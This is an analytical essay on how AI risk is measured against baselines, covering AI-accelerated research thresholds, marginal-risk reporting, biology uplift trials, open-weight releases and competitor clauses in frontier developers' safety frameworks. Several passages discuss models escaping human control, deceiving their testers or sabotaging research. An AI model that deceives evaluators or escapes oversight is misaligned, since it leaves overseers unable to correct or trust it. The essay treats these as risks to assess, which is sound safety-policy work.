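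How long this lasts depends on why E fell. If researchers have used up the easy ideas, E may stay low. If a chip shortage caused the fall and ends in year 5, E could return to 1.0 while the tools still multiply progress by 2.5, and R would jump from 1.0 to 2.5 within a year. The policy counts a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it observes, so the company could act before the shortage ended, but only if it had kept estimating E and the speed-up all along. Comparing progress with the past rate is a good way to tell whether an acceleration has begun, but it gives little warning of one.

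E matters even more to someone deciding whether to restrict AI use in research. In year 4, banning the tools would cut progress from 1.0 to 0.4, but comparing progress with the past rate would suggest that the tools had made no difference.

Estimating E is harder than finding a matched forest, because no comparable AI industry does without AI tools. A company could withhold the tools from some of its teams, but that would measure the teams' productivity, not the rate of progress. "Without AI tools" is also ambiguous. It could describe a laboratory that never had them, which corresponds to the inaction baseline, or one that switches them off tomorrow, which is closer to the stepwise baseline. Researchers who have organised their work around the tools might do worse after a sudden switch-off than if they had never used them, so an estimate based on switching the tools off could exaggerate the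 speed-up.

These difficulties are a good reason to require a doubling against the past rate as well. But when progress must be double both baselines, a high estimate of E makes the threshold harder to cross. If R reached 2.2, for example, a company that put E at 1.0 would have crossed the threshold, while one that put it at 1.2 by crediting more of the progress to extra chips would not. Forest developers had similar freedom in choosing their forecasts, and a company that wants to avoid costly safeguards has a similar motive to use it. The past rate is harder to adjust, although the policy specifies no single measure of "aggregate capabilities", and Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

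A company can also cross the threshold by fully replacing its research staff, so the threshold would cover some automation that leaves the pace unchanged. But a company whose models did nine-tenths of its research at the old pace would meet neither condition, even though its employees might understand much less of the work than before. Any warning about that company would probably have to come from a separate threshold in Anthropic's policy, which covers AI systems that a company relies on heavily and that could sabotage its work.

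## What should a new AI model's risk be compared with?

A company assessing a new model must also decide whether to compare it with a fixed baseline or one that is updated to include the AI models people can already use. In an invented example, 10% of untrained volunteers can complete a difficult laboratory task with the technology of 2023, 28% with the best AI model already available, and 30% with the new model. The new model adds 20 percentage points compared with 2023, but only 2 compared with the existing model. The company could therefore use the same data to describe the new model as a serious hazard or a minor update.

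### The dispute over open models

"Marginal risk" became a common term in AI policy during a dispute over open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Opponents of release pointed to the dangerous answers these models could give, and supporters replied that people could find much of the same information with a search engine. In 2024 Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues proposed a framework for assessing marginal risk. An analyst first describes a threat, along with the defences already in place and the risk that exists without open models, then looks for evidence that open models increase that risk. The researchers concluded that research at the time was insufficient to say how much risk open models added. Ziosi and colleagues call the framework an initial one and still treat the question as unsettled in 2026.

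In their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), the AI safety social enterprise Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI advise developers to compare an open release with existing tools and proprietary models, since a model adds little risk if it only offers what people can already get cheaply elsewhere. They criticize most evaluations for still not making this comparison systematically.

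Two models with equal test scores can differ greatly in how much they help a criminal. The company behind a closed model can block requests, watch for abuse and close accounts, while someone who downloads an open model can train its safeguards away. The fair comparison is therefore between the open model with its safeguards removed and the closed model with its safeguards working. Concordia AI and Z.AI ask developers to estimate the most that a well-resourced person could get out of the weights, which covers the open model's side of this comparison. A developer who compared only test scores might report no marginal risk for a release that made misuse much easier.

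An open release also permanently changes the baseline for everyone else, because nobody can recall the weights. The next developer can point out that criminals already have the released model.

### Pre-AI and post-AI baselines

Alaga and Chen's *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* names the two comparisons in the laboratory example. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI systems, for instance by allowing only 2023-level technology. The name is loose, since people already had ChatGPT in 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available. Alaga and Chen reviewed developers' safety frameworks and found that companies did not consistently specify which baseline they used.

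The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) shows roughly how much the wording varied. The Forum is an industry body whose members include the four companies below.

| Company | What it compared a model with in June 2025 | Does the baseline include recent AI models? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A fixed 2023 baseline, before counting safeguards | No |
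| Microsoft | Currently available tools and information | Yes, including open-weight models |
| Meta | Existing tools and resources | Yes, including other frontier models |
| Amazon | "Other publicly available research or existing tools" | Unclear |

The table leaves out provisions that let a company relax its safeguards because of a rival's, which raise questions of their own.

Williams and colleagues thought Amazon's "existing tools" might include other companies' models. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), a later study by Amazon researchers and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, used a narrower reading. It listed internet search, open literature and community forums as examples of public tools, and its comparison group could use only a traditional search engine. Chatbots were also everyday public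 tools by 2026, so someone who had read only Amazon's framework could easily have expected the baseline to include them.

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) asked whether a baseline with current AI should include the company's own systems or only its competitors'. A company that counts its own previous model can make almost any upgrade look small by releasing upgrades often. If it moved from 10% to 30% in the laboratory example through ten releases, each would add an average of only 2 percentage points.

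Anthropic's threshold for chemical and biological weapons uses the 2023 comparison, so neither a stronger rival model nor Anthropic's own last release can lower the resulting estimate. The Frontier Model Forum says that a company with a fixed standard like this may fall behind competitors with weaker safeguards, and that the comparison may count unrelated changes since 2023, such as cheaper laboratory equipment, as effects of the model. Researchers can avoid the second problem in an experiment by giving all participants today's equipment and restricting only what some of them can look up.

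The Forum uses "marginal risk" only for comparisons with what is currently possible. Williams and colleagues use the term more broadly, so a comparison with 2023 also counts. A company that says it "assesses marginal risk" may therefore be using the term in either sense.

### The control group is a baseline

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) explains that "uplift" most commonly means a change in people's capability or performance attributable to AI access. Uplift trials estimate this change by averaging over many volunteers, which is one of Holland's two ways of dealing with the missing counterfactual. The baseline is whatever the researchers let the control group use.

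*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind of hands-on laboratory work. The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete five biology tasks without human help. The 76 people in the control group could use the internet, with AI models blocked. The other 77 could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally screen for dangerous requests.

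Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. With so few successes, the data are compatible with AI cutting the completion rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it. When the team later pooled results across tasks, it estimated that AI would make success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. AI probably helped somewhat, but the trial rules out a very large effect for those models and users.

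The control group had good resources. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. If the researchers had limited the control group to textbooks, the same AI models might have appeared to help far more.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) also used an internet-only control group, but found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI also beat experts with internet access on three of the four sets of tasks, out of eight, that had expert results. Both studies' control groups had the internet without AI, so the baseline can't explain why this effect was so much larger than the one in the laboratory. The main reason is probably that people did these tasks on a computer and the laboratory tasks by hand. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*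 (2026) warns against directly comparing uplift estimates from such different kinds of study.

Gupta and colleagues used two baselines in one trial. Volunteers with limited training wrote plans for hypothetical attacks, and specialists scored the plans without knowing who had used the AI model. One group wrote plans without the model on the first day and revised them with it on the second. Two other groups worked only on the first day, one with the model and one without. The researchers could therefore compare plans written with the model to plans other people wrote without it, and each revised plan to the same person's first attempt. They confirmed a material effect for only one of the four types of weapon they studied.

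Comparing a revised plan with the same person's first attempt has the weakness of any static baseline. Nobody revised a plan without the model, so an improvement on the second day could come from the model or from the extra day of work. A group that revised its plans using only the search engine would have shown how much the extra time contributed.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) used a post-AI baseline for Beam, the company's first open-weight model. The comparison group in its uplift trial had Kimi K3, an open model that was already available. The trial found no statistically significant difference between the groups, but with only ten people in each, this is very weak evidence that there was none. Even if three people had succeeded in one group and six in the other, the difference would not have been significant.

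Even a large trial with this design would test only whether Beam adds to Kimi K3. Both models might help people far more than the internet alone. A three-group trial would estimate both effects by limiting one group to 2023-level resources, giving another the best existing model and giving the third the new model. In the laboratory example, the results would be 10%, 28% and 30%, which would show that most of the increase had happened before the new model arrived.

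Pre-AI control groups will probably become harder to create each year. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, notes that Anthropic's description of a control condition as "2023 level online resources" leaves many details to decide. Search engines now include AI, and people publish AI-generated text online, so control participants may get help from AI without asking for it. Suppose a quarter of the control group in the laboratory example effectively had the existing model's help. The group's success rate would rise from 10% to 14.5%, and the measured uplift would fall from 20 percentage points to 15.5. Hong and colleagues seem to have largely avoided this problem, since only four of their 76 controls reported using AI and excluding them changed none of the conclusions.

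The choice of volunteers is also part of the baseline, because a trial on undergraduates measures only what AI adds to undergraduates. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* points out that state programmes may gain less from AI in relative terms because they are already highly capable, but that even a modest gain could matter more when they combine it with specialists and advanced equipment.

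### How small increases add up

A company can measure its post-AI baseline accurately and still miss how much the total risk has grown. Suppose the yearly chance of some catastrophe starts at 1%, and each of twelve releases, by any company, raises it by a tenth of its previous value. After n releases, the yearly risk is 1% × 1.1ⁿ.

| Releases so far | Total risk | Rise caused by the latest release | Rise since the start |
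|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00% | – | – |
| 1 | 1.10% | 10% | 10% |
| 4 | 1.46% | 10% | 46% |
| 8 | 2.14% | 10% | 114% |
| 12 | 3.14% | 10% | 214% |

If twelve releases each increase the existing risk by 10%, starting from 1%, the risk more than triples, even though every developer can truthfully report a 10% rise. A limit of 10% over the existing risk would permit all twelve releases, but a limit of 50% over the original 1% would block the fifth, which would bring the risk to 1.61%.

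Describing every increase as "10%" also hides that each release adds more risk than the last. The first adds 0.10 percentage points and the twelfth adds 0.29. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung recommend stating increases in absolute terms because 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more deaths from shark attacks.

Alaga and Chen warn that each model can look acceptable even when the combined risk does not, a problem the Frontier Model Forum calls "risk creep". Ziosi and colleagues point to a stricter comparison in European transport, where the GAMAB principle (from the French for "globally at least as good") requires a new system to bring no more risk than the existing state of the art. A moving baseline can therefore stay level or fall, but it cannot rise. Another difference is that a new railway system often replaces an old one, while people can keep using old AI models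 alongside new ones.

Trials are unlikely to detect increases this small. Researchers would need about 1,560 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in volunteers' success from 50% to 55%, also an increase of a tenth. The trial by Hong and colleagues had about 77 in each group, and Reflection AI's had ten. Twelve companies could each run a respectable trial, find no significant difference from the previous model and wrongly conclude that their own model added no risk.

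A post-AI baseline is still the right one for deciding whether to release a particular model. If a company withholds a model, people keep the models they already have, so the baseline should include them. In the laboratory example, withholding the new model would prevent only the increase from 28% to 30%. A company that used a 2023 baseline might think it was preventing an increase ten times as large, and give up the model's benefits for very little safety.

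The same reasoning applies to models that a company uses only internally. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) says a company can support its case that an internal model is safe from misuse by employees with evidence that the model adds little to publicly available ones. An employee with bad intentions could use the public models anyway. The comparison should still account for any safeguards that the public models have and the internal one lacks.

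*Marginal Risk is BS* argues that the whole idea of marginal risk is an excuse for building dangerous systems. Its analogy is a laboratory with security so poor that it has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic, and it suggests that the existence of other dangerous laboratories would not excuse this one. A correct marginal calculation leads to the same conclusion. If ten other laboratories each carried an independent 1% risk, the chance that at least one caused a pandemic each month would be about 9.6% without this laboratory and 10.5% with it. The laboratory would still add about 0.9 points, nearly all of its own risk. Marginal risk becomes small only if somebody else would have caused the same harm anyway, and a company that relies on this argument has to show that it holds for the harm in question.

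The post's objection is stronger against how companies use marginal figures. In principle, the total can be calculated from these figures. If each developer measures the increase in percentage points from the level the last one reached, the twelve increases add up to exactly 2.14 points. But developers have to publish figures precise enough to add, and somebody has to add them. If each developer reports "no material increase", the sum is zero. If two companies release similar models in the same week, each may also leave the other's model out of its baseline, and adding their results would then count the same help to criminals twice.

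The total risk therefore needs to be measured directly, as well as by adding up reported increases. An independent body could estimate it once a year against the same pre-AI baseline, and might find that it had risen from 1% to 3.1% even if every company's report had been reassuring. Alaga and Chen recommend that developers state which baseline they use, disclose more about the factors behind the risk, and prepare to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. Concordia AI and Z.AI want developers to review periodically whether the cumulative trend in capabilities has changed what the threshold for release should be. Neither recommendation covers who should hold back when the total gets too high. If the limit were 2%, the eighth release would take the total past it, and its developer could fairly object that the first seven releases together had added five times as much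 risk as the eighth.

### Loss of control has no ordinary baseline

In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, the research organisation SaferAI calculates the harm from cyberattacks, first without AI and then with it, by multiplying four estimates:

expected yearly harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

In an invented example, 50 criminal groups each make 4 attempts a year, 5% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $2 million. The baseline harm is $20 million a year. SaferAI then asks experts how each estimate would change if attackers had a language model that could solve test problems up to a certain difficulty. If 60 groups would each make 5 attempts a year, 8% of the attempts would succeed, and the cost per success would stay the same, the yearly harm would be $48 million, of which AI would account for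 $28 million.

Experts can check such a baseline because there have been many cyberattacks. SaferAI tested this by altering three of twelve probabilities, along with the reasons given for them, before sending them to a cybersecurity specialist for review. The specialist objected to all three. This was only one person, but it suggests that an expert can tell a plausible baseline from a false one.

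The formula may also explain why SaferAI has no such baseline for loss of control, where the attacker is the AI system itself. In a world without such systems, the number of attackers is zero, so the expected harm is zero whatever the other three estimates are. Experts therefore have no past frequency to adjust. With a baseline of zero, marginal risk also equals absolute risk.

The main practical advantage of marginal risk is that an analyst can sometimes judge whether a model would double the number of cyberattacks without being able to predict that number. This doesn't work for loss of control compared with a pre-AI world, because the baseline risk is zero and the new risk can't be expressed as a multiple of it. Uplift trials don't help either, because they measure what people can do with an AI model rather than what the model might do on its own.

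Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung similarly distinguish risks that AI makes worse, such as cyberattacks, from risks that it creates, such as rogue AI. For the first kind, they usually prefer to limit the increase in risk. For the second, a company can still use a post-AI baseline by asking whether its new model is more likely to escape control than its last one. But it has to estimate both risks with hardly any past cases, and the parts of the two estimates that cancel out may not be the important ones. If the new model can deceive its testers and the old one could not, the old model's record is little help in estimating the new danger.

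A post-AI baseline can remove loss of control from an assessment altogether. Concordia AI and Z.AI leave it out of their list of risks from open-weight models because they know of no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse than proprietary release does. This judgement covers only the risk that open release adds relative to proprietary release, so it could be correct even if both were extremely dangerous.

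## May a developer count its competitors' risks in its baseline?

A company that finds its new model adds little risk beyond that of models already on sale may also relax its own safeguards. Suppose Company A's model refuses nearly every request for help with a biological weapon, and a rival then releases an equally capable model that answers many of them. If A uses a competitor baseline, meaning what rivals' models and safeguards already allow, it may decide that its own filters now prevent little harm and switch some off.

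Thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks by October 2025. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred to this kind of comparison, openly or by implication. Such comparisons are unusual in other industries. An aviation company would struggle to persuade a regulator that it could cut its safety measures because a competitor had killed more people. Biosecurity researchers do sometimes argue that one more laboratory working with a familiar virus adds little risk, but those laboratories face much stricter regulation than AI companies.

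### The developers' argument

Safeguards delay releases and turn away some honest users, such as a vaccine researcher whose question resembles a terrorist's. If the terrorist can get the same answer from a rival, A's safeguards cause these problems without preventing the attack. The vaccine researcher may switch to the rival too, taking away revenue that A could have spent on safety research. Over the years, A, the developer most worried about the danger, would also lose influence over the industry's habits and the laws that governments write.

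In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), puts a high value on Anthropic's influence on its competitors. He writes that the company was founded to reduce the overall risk from AI below what it would be if Anthropic did not exist. He expects this to happen through a "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic adopts a responsible practice and some people choose to work there because of it. Amodei asks them to explain this to the companies they turned down, and reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He thinks this works best for a leading company, but concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

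If Amodei is right about this, the case for relaxing safeguards is weaker. Rivals that copy a leading company's precautions because they compete with it for staff will probably notice when it drops them, and will then have less reason to keep their own. A would then be lowering the baseline it was responding to, which its calculation treated as fixed.

Restraint may also do a developer less commercial harm than the argument assumes. Williams and colleagues point out that a reputation for safety can attract customers and staff, prepare a company for later regulation and protect it after an accident. Anthropic's shares rose when it announced a delay to its next model on 30 November 2026, according to Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026). The market's first reaction is weak evidence, but it does not support the idea that even a short delay is commercially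 ruinous.

### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic has changed how its policy treats competitors more than once, and over successive versions the competitor baseline has gone from a rare exception to part of the policy's basic design.

| Version | What Anthropic promised | What a competitor's behaviour could change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | To pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level | In an "extreme emergency", Anthropic might loosen its restrictions to help stop a reckless developer |
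| 2.0 to 2.2, from October 2024 | Not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep risk acceptable | Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones |
| 3.0 to 3.4, from February 2026 | To carry out its own safety plans and publish its assessment of the risks | Anthropic follows its stricter recommendations for the industry only if competitors' behaviour meets certain conditions |

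GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the original promise as covering both development and deployment. The 2023 exception applied only if a clearly bad actor was scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent and AI would be useful in stopping it, and Anthropic would act only in consultation with governments.

Under the 2024 exception, Anthropic no longer had to show that relaxing its safeguards would help anyone, only that the added risk attributable to Anthropic would be "small". In the substitution formula for a unilateral pause, r(1 − sk), the 2023 text required sk to be above 1, meaning that holding back would make the world more dangerous. The 2024 text required only that sk be close to 1. Anthropic also promised that if it ever used the exception, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government for regulation. Anthropic's *Responsible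 Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still opened with the commitment to keep risks below acceptable levels, so the policy contained both that commitment and the exception for more than a year.

The February 2026 rewrite removed the promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains that the earlier policy had aimed at an acceptable absolute risk from Anthropic's own models "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". This description doesn't quite fit the 2024 and 2025 versions, which let Anthropic take other developers into account. The company now separates what it plans to do regardless of other developers from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures unilaterally. The two sets of measures differ greatly for models that can automate AI research. Anthropic plans ambitious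 security research, logs of all critical development work and systematic tests of its models' behaviour. For the industry, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that even a team backed by a leading state could not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the models.

Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause in any circumstances it thinks appropriate, and it used that freedom in November. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Amodei may extend the delay if he is not satisfied with progress by January. News reports differ on whether Anthropic is delaying the model's release, as Nolan reports, or its training, as ABC News reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Delaying training postpones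 the model itself, whereas the company could still run the model internally if only its release is delayed. In either case, Anthropic chose to wait, and a rival deciding whether to hold back too cannot count on it to make the same choice next time.

Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026 and is probably still in force. In mid-November, Zinner (2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*) found nothing on the policy's web page newer than a risk report from August.

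### When Anthropic relies on marginal risk

In the current policy, a marginal risk analysis means arguing that Anthropic's systems pose relatively less risk once the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems" are kept in mind. Special rules apply if Anthropic decides that systems like its own impose a high absolute risk across the industry, and justifies going ahead partly by such an analysis. The Risk Report it publishes every three to six months must then cover four more subjects:

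- how its present and future models and safeguards compare with those of competitors;
- how this comparison affected its assessment of the risk;
- what benefits, if any, come from keeping its models or advancing the frontier;
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage suitable regulation.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, normally approve the report. If marginal risk plays a "major role" in a decision to proceed, the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also explicitly approve it. The Trust is a separate body meant to hold the company to its public mission.

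These rules make it harder for Anthropic to rely on its competitors' risks without anyone noticing, but the company's executives decide whether the rules apply. If they judge the industry's absolute risk to be moderate instead of high, they need neither the four disclosures nor the extra approval. They could also present a marginal argument as one consideration among several, which would require the disclosures but not the approval.

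Anthropic must always report the absolute risk from its own models. For each threat, it describes the risk that remains after its safeguards, and it promises to say when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the model's marginal contribution is limited. Before 2026, Anthropic was not supposed to proceed if the absolute risk was too high, but now it has to disclose and justify that risk instead.

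Much of the argument depends on the word "unavoidably". A rival's risks may be unavoidable for Anthropic acting alone, but a government with authority over both companies could reduce them. Because Anthropic has a duty to report on its advocacy, it must at least say whether it has tried to improve the baseline it relies on.

### Commitments that depend on competitors

Appendix A of the policy lists three situations in which Anthropic's conduct depends on what other developers do. The first two concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the policy's threshold for automated AI research.

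| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can |
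| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily by delaying |

The appendix contains no commitment for the case people worry about most, in which a careless competitor is close behind. One such competitor releases Anthropic from the second commitment, even if all the others are careful. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in situations the appendix does not cover, but does not promise to.

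Anthropic also expects that it will often lack the information to tell whether one of these situations applies. Each commitment depends on clear or strong evidence about competitors, so without that information the company will usually be free to proceed. Regulatory analysis has the same problem with the burden of proof, because an unproven effect often counts as zero.

The first two commitments may soon be tested. Zinner reports that Anthropic told investors in a 10 November 2026 filing that it had met the threshold for automated research, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models. Anthropic did not think its newest released model had met the threshold. If a highly capable model is now imminent, Anthropic would still need the required evidence about its competitors before it was bound to delay.

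### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

Companies often revise their safety frameworks, but as of October 2025, the competitor clauses in three other developers' frameworks differed mainly in what a company had to show before using them.

| Company | When a competitor's model matters | Conditions or consequence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities and no comparable safeguards | OpenAI may adjust its own safeguards if it meets several conditions |
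| Google DeepMind | Public models have similar capabilities and weaker security | Google DeepMind may adjust the security level it recommends |
| Meta | The harmful scenario could occur without Meta's model | The model does not reach Meta's "critical" threshold |

OpenAI set the most demanding conditions. Before relaxing its safeguards, it had to confirm rigorously that the other developer's model was dangerous and lacked comparable safeguards, and judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also had to announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's and share information to support that claim. Because OpenAI needed evidence about competitors before it could lower its safeguards, uncertainty kept them in place. Uncertainty has the opposite effect in Anthropic's appendix, where the company's extra commitments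 apply only once it has evidence about competitors.

A requirement to stay safer than a competitor is a weak limit by itself. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards rate 9 on a ten-point scale and the other developer's rate 2. OpenAI could drop to 3 and still be more protective. The condition about overall risk would have to prevent this, and OpenAI itself judges whether that condition is met.

Between February and September 2025, Google DeepMind moved away from competitor comparisons in its framework. Under the earlier version, the company's adoption of its own protocols depended partly on whether others adopted similar ones. The September version dropped that sentence but kept a narrower provision about security (protecting a model's weights from theft). The competitor argument is strongest for security, because someone who can download an equivalent model has little reason to steal one. The European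 Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI seems to allow comparisons with open models for security measures, but Williams and colleagues found it less clear whether companies may make them for other safeguards.

Under Meta's definition, a model reached the critical threshold only if a catastrophic scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Suppose two companies release models in the same week, and either model would be enough for a terrorist to carry out an attack. Removing just one model would not prevent the attack, because the terrorist could use the other. Neither model would therefore be critical by Meta's definition, although the attack could not happen if both companies had withheld their models.

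### How the August 2026 Risk Report justified proceeding

Anthropic's most recent full assessment, its *Risk Report* (2026), mainly defended the absolute level of risk. Its case on misalignment, the danger that models act against their developers' intentions, rested on eight claims about the company's own models, safeguards and analysis. They included claims that expected harm from known misalignment is low and that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly. None of the eight concerned competitors. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents.

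The report did discuss competitors elsewhere. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed its coverage of both the absolute risk and the marginal risk "given everyone else exists". But a company that rates its absolute risk as low has little need to justify its decision by comparison with other developers, so the marginal analysis was probably not essential to the decision to proceed. The harder case will come when Anthropic first rates a risk as high and still wants to continue.

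Anthropic's policy also requires it to explain whether benefits justify the risks. According to a news item on Webull, the company said its models still passed a "societal cost-benefit test", with the benefits of current deployment outweighing the identified risks. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic had listed three kinds of benefit from operating as a frontier company: especially beneficial uses of AI, work that makes risk-reducing practices feasible for others, and informing the world about AI.

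A developer needs to measure its benefits against the same baseline as its risks. Suppose Company A's work creates four percentage points of risk and $100 billion of benefits, and rivals would replace three-quarters of both if A stopped. A's marginal contribution is then one point of risk and $25 billion of benefits. If A reported one point of risk and the full $100 billion, its ratio of benefits to risk would look four times as high as it is. An honest company can use absolute figures for both or marginal figures for both.

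Rivals would find some of the benefits Anthropic lists harder to replace than ordinary products. If no other company would have published a certain safety technique or disclosed a certain failure, Anthropic can fairly count the whole benefit of doing so. It also has to count the harm of speeding up its rivals, which Amodei admits is a side effect of leading. These effects on other companies may well be larger than the direct effects of any one model, and they are much harder to measure.

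### What a company would have to establish

Williams and colleagues break the case for lowering safeguards into three steps. A company must show that another model has crossed a threshold of dangerous capability, that this model lacks equivalent safeguards, and that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the total risk. In October 2025, the frameworks did not explain how companies would carry out any of these steps.

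The first step is hard even for a company's own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stronger protections because it could not yet tell whether the model needed them. More recently, Anthropic and the nonprofit evaluator METR disagreed about the threshold for automated research, which requires the pace of AI progress to double. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed this threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated from Anthropic's figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just short of the required 2. If Anthropic and METR can disagree about Anthropic's models even though METR had extensive access to private data, a competitor who relies on press releases and public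 tests should be less confident.

Outsiders can easily underestimate another company's safeguards, because developers keep some secret and others leave no visible trace in a model's answers. Two companies may also train their models differently and achieve equal protection. Evaluators can help only if companies give them enough access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which covers another part of Anthropic's report, relied solely on the company's internal version. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. A company is unlikely to give a rival even that much access.

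The errors will probably not cancel out, because a company that wants to lower its safeguards has a commercial reason to think its rival is capable and careless. It may also overrate its own protections. Underrating the rival's capability or overrating the rival's safeguards would only lead it to keep protections it could have relaxed.

For the third step, Williams and colleagues list three conditions that would have to hold for the risk of misuse to stay the same.

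| Condition | How it could fail | Their judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals know about the rival's weaker model | They use a better-known model and never find out that another would help them | Questionable |
| Criminals can easily switch to it | It needs expensive hardware or technical skill, especially if it is an open model | Questionable |
| Using both models gives no extra advantage | One model is better at planning and the other at writing code | Unlikely |

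The first two conditions determine how much substitution there is. Suppose 100 people try to misuse Company A's model and its safeguards stop all of them. If 70 know about the rival's model and 56 of those bother to switch, A's safeguards still stop 44 attempts, so A would be wrong to call them useless just because an alternative exists. The third condition can make the risk greater than substitution alone would suggest, because the 56 who switched could combine the two models if A dropped its safeguards too.

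### Why accidents and loss of control add up

The competitor argument fails almost completely for accidents, such as a chatbot giving dangerous medical advice or encouraging a suicidal user. Most people harmed this way are using the product they already have, rather than looking for the weakest safeguards as a terrorist would.

Suppose weak safeguards lead to serious harm for one user in a million each year, and strong safeguards reduce this to one in ten million. A rival with weak safeguards has 50 million users and harms 50 of them. Company A has 200 million users and harms 20 with strong safeguards, but would harm 200 with weak ones. Weakening its safeguards would therefore harm 180 more people a year, regardless of how many the rival harms. Even if half of A's users found the strong safeguards so annoying that they moved to the rival, only 110 of A's original users would be harmed, still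 far fewer than 200.

The risks of losing control also tend to add up. If each of two models independently has a 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one does is 1.99%. Williams and colleagues add that escaped models could share code and strategies or amplify each other's harmful behaviour, so the combined danger might be greater than the sum of the separate risks. The total would be smaller if both models were likely to fail in the same circumstances and with the same result, but a company would need evidence of this before relying on it.

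Even a company that got all of these estimates right could contribute to a decline in standards, because small increases in risk accumulate from one release to the next. A single careless developer could also give several others a reason to lower their safeguards at the same time, even if they all acted in good faith.

### Krueger's objection and Karnofsky's defence

The AI researcher David Krueger rejects this reasoning altogether in *Marginal Risk is BS*, the post with the analogy of the badly secured laboratory. Even the calculation posted in reply, in which a third developer adds little to an already enormous risk, is not reassuring. Suppose a developer has an independent 20% chance of causing a global catastrophe. In an otherwise safe world, it adds 20 points of risk. If its rivals have already brought the risk to 85%, it adds only 3 points, because it makes a difference only in the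 15% of cases where they don't cause a catastrophe themselves. The developer's models and safeguards are identical in both situations. A low marginal figure may therefore reflect how high the risk already is, and a company that published only the 3 points would be reassuring the public when the total risk was 88%.

But Krueger's objection leaves open what the developer should do. If a careless rival would take the developer's place and make the outcome worse, somebody who cares only about the outcome should want the developer to stay. The laboratory analogy omits this possibility, since closing one leaky laboratory does not normally cause another to open. The dispute is partly about whether a rival would replace an AI developer that left, and evidence about rivals' likely reactions could help settle it.

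Holden Karnofsky, who promoted "if-then commitments" for AI in 2024 and now works at Anthropic, has defended the 2026 change. An if-then commitment is a developer's promise to take a certain precaution if a model shows a certain dangerous capability. Anthropic's original promise to pause was one of the best-known examples. Karnofsky's case for giving it up, which is broadly the same as the policy's, is that a company should not bind itself to a step that would leave the world less safe if nobody else took it.

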